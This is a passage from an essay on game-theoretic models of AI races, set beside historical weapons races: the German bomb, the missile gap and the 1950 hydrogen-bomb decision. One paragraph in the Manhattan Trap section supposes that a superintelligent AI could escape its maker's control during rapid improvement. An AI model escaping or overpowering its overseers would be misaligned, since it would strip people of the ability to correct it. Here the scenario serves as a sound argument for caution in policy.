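where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. If *m* is 50, the same lead gives a chance of over 99%. Armstrong's model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

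A race is more dangerous when a small lead settles the outcome, because a state then gains more by cutting corners on safety. If states know only their own capability, or nobody's, the risk always rises as the race becomes more decisive in this sense, unless the risk is zero. For races in which capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues proved only that the risk is higher when the race is extremely decisive than when it is decided almost entirely by luck.

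They also corrected the result about information. Knowing nobody's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but whether making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private depends on decisiveness. In their main example, with enmity 0.9 and µ at 1.44, secrecy is safer when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6, and openness is safer below that. With openness, two states may learn that they are close in capability, in which case both cut corners, or that they are far apart, in which case the laggard has little reason to take risks and the leader has room to take precautions. As luck comes to matter more, the second effect outweighs the first.

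Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite program until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and showed that it was further along than he had thought. The United States put up its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race with its rivals. Argentina and Brazil could have built such weapons but knew how far behind they were, and they stayed out of the nuclear race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, and the cases have other explanations. For example, the risk of foreign retaliation against a bomb program could have been enough to deter Argentina and Brazil, whatever they knew about the gap.

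A more important change for AI is to drop Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that a losing team's system does no harm. If the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each side benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With enmity at 1 and no information about capabilities, the level of safety states choose can fall by half when winner and loser contribute equally to the danger. This version is probably more realistic, because AI companies that come second usually release their systems anyway.

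### Safer technology, riskier choices

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) identifies conditions under which better safety techniques make a race more dangerous. In its model, two states advance through three levels of knowledge about a technology, partly by chance. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. It can deploy without risk only once it reaches the top level.

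In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can be content to wait, and if the state behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at once. So if engineers reduce that chance from 21% to 16% and the other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further reductions do make the race safer, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version and cannot respond by taking more risk.

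Making a technology safer can lead rivals to take more risks with it, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. The effect is weaker between bitter rivals, who would deploy a dangerous system anyway, so almost any improvement in safety is a gain. Where rivals are only moderately hostile and are holding back because they fear the technology, a small improvement can be worse than none. Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists might sometimes wait to share safety results until they have made the technology much safer.

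In their model, a clear lead can make a race safer or more dangerous than a close one, depending on the enmity between the rivals and the quality of the laggard's technology. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it already has, it gambles because it is behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

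### The Manhattan Trap

All these models assume that the winner gains a prize. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two beliefs that someone has to hold to favor an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper does not defend either belief, but argues that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be disastrous, for three reasons.

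The most immediate danger of such a race is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expects superintelligence to make its deterrent useless has reason to attack the data centers before the project is finished. It would refrain if it did not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing either. It would also refrain if it did not know about the project, but a project that needs so much power and so many chips is hard to hide. Or it might think it could win, but then the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety. Spying does not solve this, because a rival that can steal the research keeps the race close, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

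An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be able to defeat its maker if it escaped control. AI would give one state a decisive lead only if it improved too fast for others to catch up or intervene, and methods of control are most likely to fail when AI is improving that fast.

Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its AI, a few people would hold power that no court or legislature could check, so an American project meant to protect democracy from an authoritarian rival could end it at home.

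If these dangers are large enough, the game is a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Inspection then does not have to be perfect, because the worse a race would be for both sides, the less each side needs to trust the other in order to hold back.

Their own counterexample shows that the decision to build depends on the probabilities. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. It considers any Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will build. In the terms of the previous section, *a* is 10%, *s* × *b* is 20%, and the example assumes complete displacement. An agreement would change the decision if it lowered the chance that China builds to below 10%.

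### Evidence from role-play

Katzke and Futerman cite both theory and a role-playing game as evidence of the danger of war. In the game, Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions over several simulated years. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the observations of facilitators who had run it 43 times over four years. In these games, states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain. Cyberattacks and sudden crises changed the course of many games.

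Role-play like this can reveal moves that a two-player model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's research. It can't show how often real governments would make those moves, because players can start a war without risking real cities. The designers also decide how fast AI advances and how much a leader gains, so repeated attacks by runners-up may partly reflect rules that leave them no other hope. Playing many games doesn't fix this, because all 43 share the same basic design.

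### A reply, and some newer models

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that their two beliefs do not settle how large the dangers are, and they explicitly take no position on how likely loss of control is. An extremely dangerous technology can still be worth racing for if the benefit of winning is larger than the danger. Their point about democracy is also stronger as a warning than as a prediction, because the leaders who decide whether to race may be the ones who would hold the power.

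Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give this reply a precise form, though they did not write it as one. In their model for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both pay a cost for the added danger. Acceleration is tempting if

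(gain in the chance of being first) × (value of first place − value of second place) > shared cost

Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. The temptation to accelerate is then 0.3 × (100 − 20), or 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is below 24 and a stag hunt if it is above. Katzke and Futerman would have to show that the harm is above 24, and someone who says that racing is inevitable would have to show that it is below.

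In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. A shared cost of 14 leaves a net temptation to accelerate of 10. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint holds only if the normal pace earns at least 10 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 10%, an advantage of about 1.1 is enough. So restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, provided that the slower pace earns more in the short run. That assumption is doubtful, since companies that release products sooner often earn more from them.

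A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a friendlier result for slowing down by changing what restraint means. In its model, if both sides refrain, nobody builds superintelligence at all. A lone builder either wins or loses control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of losing control is below

value of winning / (value of winning + badness of losing control)

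Someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer mutual restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival. That does matter in RAND's model, because the countries in it only slow down and one of them still comes second. So fear of coming second is a better objection to agreeing to slow down than to agreeing to stop, as long as both sides keep the agreement.

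Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post quotes, doubts that they would. He argued in 2024 that "breakout" from a treaty would be too easy, because a short burst of work could give the cheater superintelligence and a decisive lead. The formula describes what each side wants when it is sure the other will comply, so it doesn't address his claim that neither could be sure.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, each state either pauses or races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it races and wins. The harm of a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with decisiveness of 10, the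 paper's formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once this multiple reaches about 1.6. Pausing while the other side races is the better choice only once it reaches about 8.9. Between those figures the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice.

A lead changes this sharply. If one state is 0.2 ahead and the cost exceeds about 1.4 units, its best choice is to pause, whatever its rival does. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the cost reaches about 3.6 units. Between those two costs, the leader pauses and the laggard exploits it, as people who warn against unilateral restraint expect.

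In this model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence with full precautions, and can still get there first. Against an evenly matched rival that races, it does so 18% of the time. A state that stopped development would have no chance of getting there first, so the figures understate what a state would lose by pausing alone, as most people would understand the word.

Not every recent model leads toward restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds repeated rounds, new weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only after he adds growing existential risks.

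### What the objections need from these models

The replacement objection claims that a careful builder improves the race by joining it. Teams in Armstrong's model initially differ only in capability, and competition determines how careful they are. With enmity 1, µ at 1.5 and public capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 52% to 63%. If the newcomer replaces one of the two teams instead, the risk stays at 52%, because it faces the same pressures as the team it replaced. To lower the risk, it would have to bring a larger lead, less enmity, or a concern for safety that it would keep under competition, and anyone using this objection should say which of these they expect.

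The influence objection depends on how rivals respond to the safety methods that insiders develop. The methods help if rivals adopt them and are already taking every risk they can. If rivals were holding back out of fear, Stafford's result applies, and insiders could make matters worse if their methods make a dangerous system look barely acceptable.

The verification objection works only in a game where a small doubt about the other side makes restraint irrational. A prisoner's dilemma is such a game, and so is a stag hunt in which being the only one to hold back is ruinous. The models also suggest a different problem with inspections, which could reveal how close two rivals are in the race as well as whether they are complying. In a very decisive race, that knowledge is dangerous if the agreement later collapses.

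The argument that it is too early to slow AI is weak in RAND's repeated game, because restraint is easiest to sustain while the prize is distant. Armstrong's result about extra teams gives some support to the argument that it is too late, and more if AI development has become more decisive over time.

The backfire objection holds only if the leader uses its lead to be safer. The leader does so in Armstrong's model with public capabilities and enmity 1, where shrinking its lead from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers its safety level by 0.1. But Stafford and colleagues find that letting a rival catch up can reduce the danger if the rival is desperate and nearly capable enough to win.

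Most of these conclusions depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9 in their main example, and Stafford and colleagues tried 0.3 and 0.6, but none of them estimated it for any pair of real states. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but they expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers still have to search widely for ideas that work. By that test, an AI race would be more decisive if progress came from enlarging known systems than if it required a new idea. In Roussel's model, halving decisiveness from 10 to 5 cuts the threshold for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

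Roussel and colleagues based their 15% risk of catastrophe on surveys of AI researchers, so the figure reflects opinion about an event that has never happened. The lead is the easiest of the four inputs to observe, since people can test American and Chinese systems the same way and estimate the gap in months. But in the models, the size of a lead is the amount of extra safety the leader can add and still finish first, and nobody knows how much extra safety a lead of a given number of months would allow.

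## The German bomb and the missile gap: racing against a misjudged rival

The models above assume that the rival wants the prize. But the United States has twice raced hard against a rival that was making little effort. In the Second World War it raced Nazi Germany to the atomic bomb, and around 1960 it raced the Soviet Union to build long-range missiles. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) compares the two cases to warn AI researchers who might one day feel obliged to race China.

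### Why Americans feared a German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that German research had begun. Roosevelt appointed a committee, but by November 1941 his government had spent only about $300,000 on fission.

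*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes what American scientists knew by the summer of 1942, when their estimates of the German lead ranged from six months to three years. Germany controlled Europe's most productive uranium mine and its only working plant for heavy water, which some reactors need. It had captured leading physics laboratories in Paris and Copenhagen. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best physicist, had toured the United States in 1939, turned down every job colleagues offered him, and gone home. Peter Debye, who had run the main physics institute in Berlin, reported that the authorities had forced him out and would not tell him what was happening there.

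Some of the evidence was bad, including a secondhand story in 1941 that the Germans already had a chain reaction. Even the good evidence showed only that Germany was able to try to build a bomb. But nobody in the United States knew of a reason it wouldn't, and Houghton calls the fear reasonable.

### What Germany had decided

In early 1942 a 150-page report urged the German army's weapons office to expand uranium research to an industrial scale. The army refused and never reconsidered. The historian Mark Walker explains in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the war had turned against Germany, materials were scarce, and a bomb was a distant prospect. Walker found that the army had decided months before a June 1942 meeting with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, although Heisenberg later traced the decision to that meeting.

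Germany's uranium project continued as laboratory research, with a wartime budget of about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, point out that nobody in the project ever properly worked out how a bomb would function. They conclude that Germany never started a bomb program, rather than starting one that failed.

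The Americans learned in late 1944 that the German bomb project was years behind their own. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had taken charge of atomic intelligence the year before and sent a unit called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. It entered Strasbourg on November 25 and found several physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. They said little, but their letters and papers showed that as late as August the Germans had only just begun work on a reactor. Samuel Goudsmit, the unit's chief scientist, judged that they were "about as far as we were in 1940."

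Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, was so confident in the findings that he told Eisenhower's chief of staff the army could take another two years to win the war. Groves was more guarded. He wrote in March 1945 that the papers tended to confirm that Germany was behind.

### Why the project went on

Goudsmit expected to be home by Christmas. Instead, Alsos received more staff and equipment in January, and Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence was already beginning to shift its focus to the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project also continued, which Popp and colleagues attribute to its immense momentum and the war in the Pacific.

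Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he says he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

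Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the project because of Germany. He says the reason they most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations were correct. Some argued that a quick end to the war with Japan would save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos ordered him not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so he could not make his case to colleagues it might have persuaded.

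Rotblat wrote this 40 years afterwards, and historians have questioned parts of it. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive also contradict some of his account. But the Alsos records independently confirm that the Americans learned of Germany's failure in late 1944 and kept working on the bomb.

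The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift in the project's goal, from deterring Germany to striking first, with Japan as the target. The case for racing Germany was the replacement objection that if we do not build the bomb, Hitler will. This objection did not apply to Japan, because American intelligence had dismissed it as an atomic threat, and Houghton reports that there was no considerable effort even to look for a Japanese bomb. The new argument was that using the bomb would end the war sooner. That may have been a good argument, but it needed separate evidence because the fear of a German bomb did not support it.

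### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik. That November the Gaither Report, from a committee advising President Eisenhower, warned of a coming "missile gap." Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled secret 1958 forecasts that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959. A force of that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

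The table shows how the estimates for 1961 fell. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| Mid-1961 | Joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 |

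The estimate in the last row draws on photographs from the first American spy satellites. The State Department has since published part of that estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which describes a "sharp downward revision" in the number of Soviet ICBMs based on new information. The same information strongly supported the existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could not reach America. Ellsberg remembered the Soviet ICBM count as exactly four, against about 40 American ones, but America was ahead even by the official figure.

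Before reconnaissance satellites, analysts had few missiles to count and had to reason from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* treated as crucial whether those leaders would think a rapid build-up feasible by 1961. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was reorganizing his armed forces, which could look like preparation for an all-out missile drive, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. He also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages."

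### Who gained, and how Moscow responded

Khrushchev gained prestige from his bluff. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans, though Belfield notes that it is still unclear how far he believed in it. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, had the highest estimate. According to a popular history by John D. Gresham, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to match the size of the American force to the Soviet one. General Thomas Power, whose Strategic Air Command stood to receive the missiles, was pressing for about 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, about ten times as many as the country eventually built.

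None of this proves that the Air Force was dishonest. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so their low estimate suited them too, and even their estimate was at least twice the September figure.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, made a speech showing that Washington knew it was ahead. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, and Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, says that Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later they tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Belfield presents the test as a response to the speech, but the speech can hardly have been the main cause, because such a bomb takes more than nine days to build.

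The longer-term effect on missiles was probably more important. An American estimate made before the gap disappeared predicted that Soviet plans after 1961 would depend substantially on what the United States built. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, Soviet leaders then made greater sacrifices than analysts expected in order to match or exceed American missile deployments. A declassified estimate published by The Black Vault puts the Soviet force in October 1972 at about 1,527 ICBM launchers, which was well above the American total.

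The Soviet lead that Americans had feared in 1958 did eventually appear, at least in numbers of launchers. This looks partly like one of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and nobody can say how many launchers they would have had if the United States had built fewer.

### Three different mistakes

Given the incomplete evidence available in 1939, it was reasonable to fear a German bomb, although the fear proved false. The belief was not self-sealing, because evidence could refute it, and captured documents eventually did.

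A belief can also survive because the people who hold it have no reason to check it. Until 1943, no American agency had the job of finding out how far Germany had got, perhaps because the scientists intended to build the bomb as fast as they could whatever the answer. With the missile gap, the Air Force and Kennedy's campaign both benefited from a high estimate of Soviet missiles. Such a belief can be refuted, but in practice it is self-sealing until somebody else checks it. The CIA and the satellite program checked the missile gap, and belief in it lasted only about four years.

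The Manhattan Project after Strasbourg shows that people can keep supporting a project after their original reason for it is gone. If supporters supply a new reason each time they lose an old one, no fact about the rival can count against the project. A new reason may be better than the old one, but it is fair to ask whether anyone would have started the project for that reason alone. In 1939 nobody was proposing to spend $2 billion on an atomic bomb to use against Japan.

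### The case for insurance

A commenter objected that Belfield's essay showed hindsight bias, since nobody in 1940 could rule out a German bomb. Belfield agreed that, given the evidence they had, the scientists were arguably right to join.

Decision theory supports them. As LSE's *Daniel Ellsberg real life decision theory* (2023) explains, the standard account tells a person to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is building a weapon, *L* the harm that having your own would prevent if so, and *C* the full cost of building it. Building is worthwhile when

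p × L > C

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, building is the better choice whenever *p* is above 5%, even if the rival probably isn't building. A German monopoly was possible. Popp and colleagues think a few plutonium bombs might have been ready by 1944 if Germany had launched an aggressive program by mid-1940. If America had assumed the best and done nothing, it would have had no bombs of its own to counter them.

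Assuming that rivals are always slower than they look would be just as dangerous. American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. In the 1960s, after the missile gap had embarrassed them, analysts tended to underestimate Soviet missile forces.

But by the same formula, the insurance stops being worthwhile once *p* is low enough. If the evidence from Strasbourg lowered *p* to 1%, the expected benefit fell to 1, well below the cost. Rotblat reasoned in much this way. *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had doubted his reason for being at Los Alamos but stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut, and left once he learned they had stopped.

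By late 1944 the government had already spent much of the money, so a defender of the project could argue that the remaining cost was lower than 5. But *C* also includes the dangers that building creates. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was already warning Rotblat of a nuclear arms race between East and West, and almost all of that danger was still to come. Unlike ordinary insurance, which doesn't make a fire more likely, building weapons can add to the danger by giving a rival a reason to build its own.

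### When to look again

British scientists had reason almost from the start to doubt that Germany was racing to build a bomb. Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum with Otto Frisch first explained how a bomb could work, read German physics journals in the early years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash program. He and Klaus Fuchs surveyed the journals again in August 1942, when the Manhattan Project formally began, and found little to alarm them. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb program would have needed. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied these papers systematically.

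In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos, examined a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a point decisive for making a bomb. He warned that the ignorance might be faked. He was right to consider this, but if secrecy is a sign of a bomb program and openness may be a trick, journals alone can never show whether a program exists. That takes evidence that is hard to fake, such as laboratories, factories and private letters. Although the journals could not have justified stopping in 1942, they could have justified sending someone to look then, a year before Groves took over atomic intelligence.

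Investigating the German project was also cheap. Goudsmit joked that Alsos might have cost more than the entire German project. Even if it cost as much, that was about $4 million, or one five-hundredth of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about a rival can make a close race more dangerous, but the race with Germany was not close.

The missile gap forecasts kept failing, which was a warning sign. Analysts who had expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959 should have asked why they had not found them, and by 1961 some were asking. A document published by the US State Department shows that intelligence agencies disagreed that year over whether the Soviet Union had "a few" launchers or as many as 125, and called the joint estimate "probably too high." The September count then gave McNamara reason to reconsider the size of the American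 force as well as the estimate of the Soviet one. He never bought the 10,000 missiles Power wanted, but according to Belfield the build-up did not slow in 1962.

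## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

The Soviet Union really was working on a hydrogen bomb, which distinguishes this case from the German bomb and the missile gap. The Americans who wanted to build one argued that the Soviet Union would do so whatever the United States did, and they were largely right about Soviet plans. No other weapons decision involved an argument closer to the replacement objection people now make about AI.

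The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and President Truman announced the news on September 23. Most of the responses that officials in Washington considered were extensions of existing work, such as mining more uranium and making more atomic bombs. One was to build a new kind of weapon, called the Super, which nobody yet knew how to make work. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms (fission). The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite the fusion of hydrogen atoms, and its designers could make it as powerful as they liked by adding cheap fuel.

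On October 5, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear weapons work, asked his colleagues for a hydrogen bomb effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the bomb since the early 1940s, was soon lobbying for the effort too, along with Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

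### Two ways of saying no

The Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), for an opinion. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of them would endorse such an effort. They still supported other work on nuclear weapons. They wanted more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and they favored work on "boosters", atomic bombs that burn a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient.

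They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide." They hoped this example would help limit war. They also answered the objection that the Soviets might build it anyway. An American program would not deter the Soviets from building a Super, they wrote, and if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the terms used earlier, they put displacement at zero and denied that the United States needed its own Super to make a Soviet one matter less.

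Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex. They condemned the weapon in even stronger moral terms but also proposed inviting other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because instruments outside a country would very probably detect a test. The whole committee had already agreed that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so a country could not be sure it had the weapon without running a test that would probably reveal it had broken the pledge.

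Fermi and Rabi, who were in the minority, did not say clearly what America should do if other countries refused to sign, but the committee's joint report describes the minority as wanting a commitment that depended on the Soviet response. They were therefore proposing coordinated restraint, while the majority wanted America to hold back unilaterally.

### The replies

Supporters of the Super said that the Soviets were bound to get it eventually, so giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best. Teller also had personal reasons to distrust the Soviet government. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes him on his friend Lev Landau, a Soviet physicist and once an ardent communist, whom Stalin's police jailed in 1938. The arrest helped persuade Teller that Stalin's rule was not much better than Hitler's.

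Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, set out his case as numbered premises and conclusions. He argued that the Soviets were technically capable of building the hydrogen bomb, that they might have started years earlier, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. If the United States alone renounced the bomb, the Soviets could easily end up as the only ones with it. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe a renunciation, and warned that reversing it at a tense moment might look like a declaration of hostile intent.

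The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the shortest version of the argument in *The United States Military Position* (1949). In it, General Omar Bradley wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere."

Strauss and Bradley both addressed only unilateral renunciation. That was a fair reply to the six members of the majority, but it left Fermi and Rabi unanswered. Strauss had supported a form of bargaining two weeks earlier, though he didn't mention it in his own letter. On November 9, David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, sent Truman the commissioners' views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). Three of the five opposed building the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted Truman to first approach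 Moscow through secret channels about controlling all weapons of mass destruction, and to go ahead with the bomb if the approach failed or seemed unlikely to succeed soon.

McMahon answered the pledge idea directly in a long letter to Truman, which the US State Department has since published. He objected that the United States had insisted since 1946 that only strict international control could make the world safe from atomic weapons, yet its advisers would now settle for "a mere paper pledge." He had heard that distant instruments would not detect traces of fusion fuel after a test. Even if they did, he saw little use in learning that the Soviets nearly had the Super if the United States was too far behind to catch up.

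McMahon also thought the majority was contradicting itself. If the Super could do no more than existing bombs, he saw no reason to single it out, and if it was vastly more destructive, he did not see how atomic bombs could be an adequate reply. By his count, it would take about 143 atomic bombs to devastate the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. But he also gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad, the two largest Soviet targets, as about 120 and 110 square miles. A weapon can be far more dangerous to humanity without being much more useful to a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities.

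His doubt about detection was a more serious challenge to the pledge. All five commissioners, including Strauss, had told Truman they believed the United States could detect a first Soviet test of the Super. American analysts recognized at once that some of the energy from the Soviet test of August 1953 came from fusion.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy thought neither scientist ever gave a solid reason.

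The three men met Truman on January 31, 1950, with a recommendation to go ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said, "In that case, we have no choice. We'll go ahead." The story comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public that work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop it.

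Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. His question did not cover whether they would build one if the United States held back, though the Joint Chiefs had already told him that they would. It also did not cover whether they would hold back if the United States offered to do the same, and he had almost no information about that.

Bundy wrote that nobody presented this third choice to the president. That is slightly too strong, because Lilienthal's memorandum gave the Fermi–Rabi proposal one sentence and McMahon had attacked it in his letter. But no one worked it out in detail or argued for it. Fermi and Rabi respected the secrecy rules and did not lobby, and the officials who prepared papers for the three men never studied it. Oppenheimer, who understood the idea, warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan looser than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too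 much argument in Washington to be ready in time. The Soviets had repeatedly rejected the 1946 plan because it required inspectors on their territory. The pledge required no inspectors, so their rejection of the plan is weak evidence of how they would have answered the pledge.

### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet interest in a superbomb went back at least to October 1945. That month, according to Physics Today, the London *Times* reported a physicist's claim that much larger bombs were possible, and within days Soviet intelligence had added the subject to its questions for Niels Bohr. A small group led by Yakov Zeldovich was working on a design by 1946. In June 1948 the government set up a second group, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov. In February 1950, weeks after Truman's announcement, Soviet ministers ordered work on a bomb using Sakharov's design. The target date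 for the bomb was 1954, according to Physics Today.

So the Soviet program did not begin as a response to Truman, but it did respond to a belief about America. The second Soviet group was created because of reports from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that the reports were so elaborate that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort. In fact, the Super had a low priority at Los Alamos in 1948. According to Physics Today, Sakharov, like his American counterparts, justified his work by the danger that the other side would get a monopoly. The Soviets were also making the replacement objection, and they were wrong about the American effort when they stepped up their program.

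The table shows how the race went.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 500 kilotons |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | Sakharov's "layer cake", partly fusion | 400 kilotons |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | "Bravo", adaptable for delivery by aircraft | 15 megatons |
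| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first true Soviet hydrogen bomb | 1.6 megatons |

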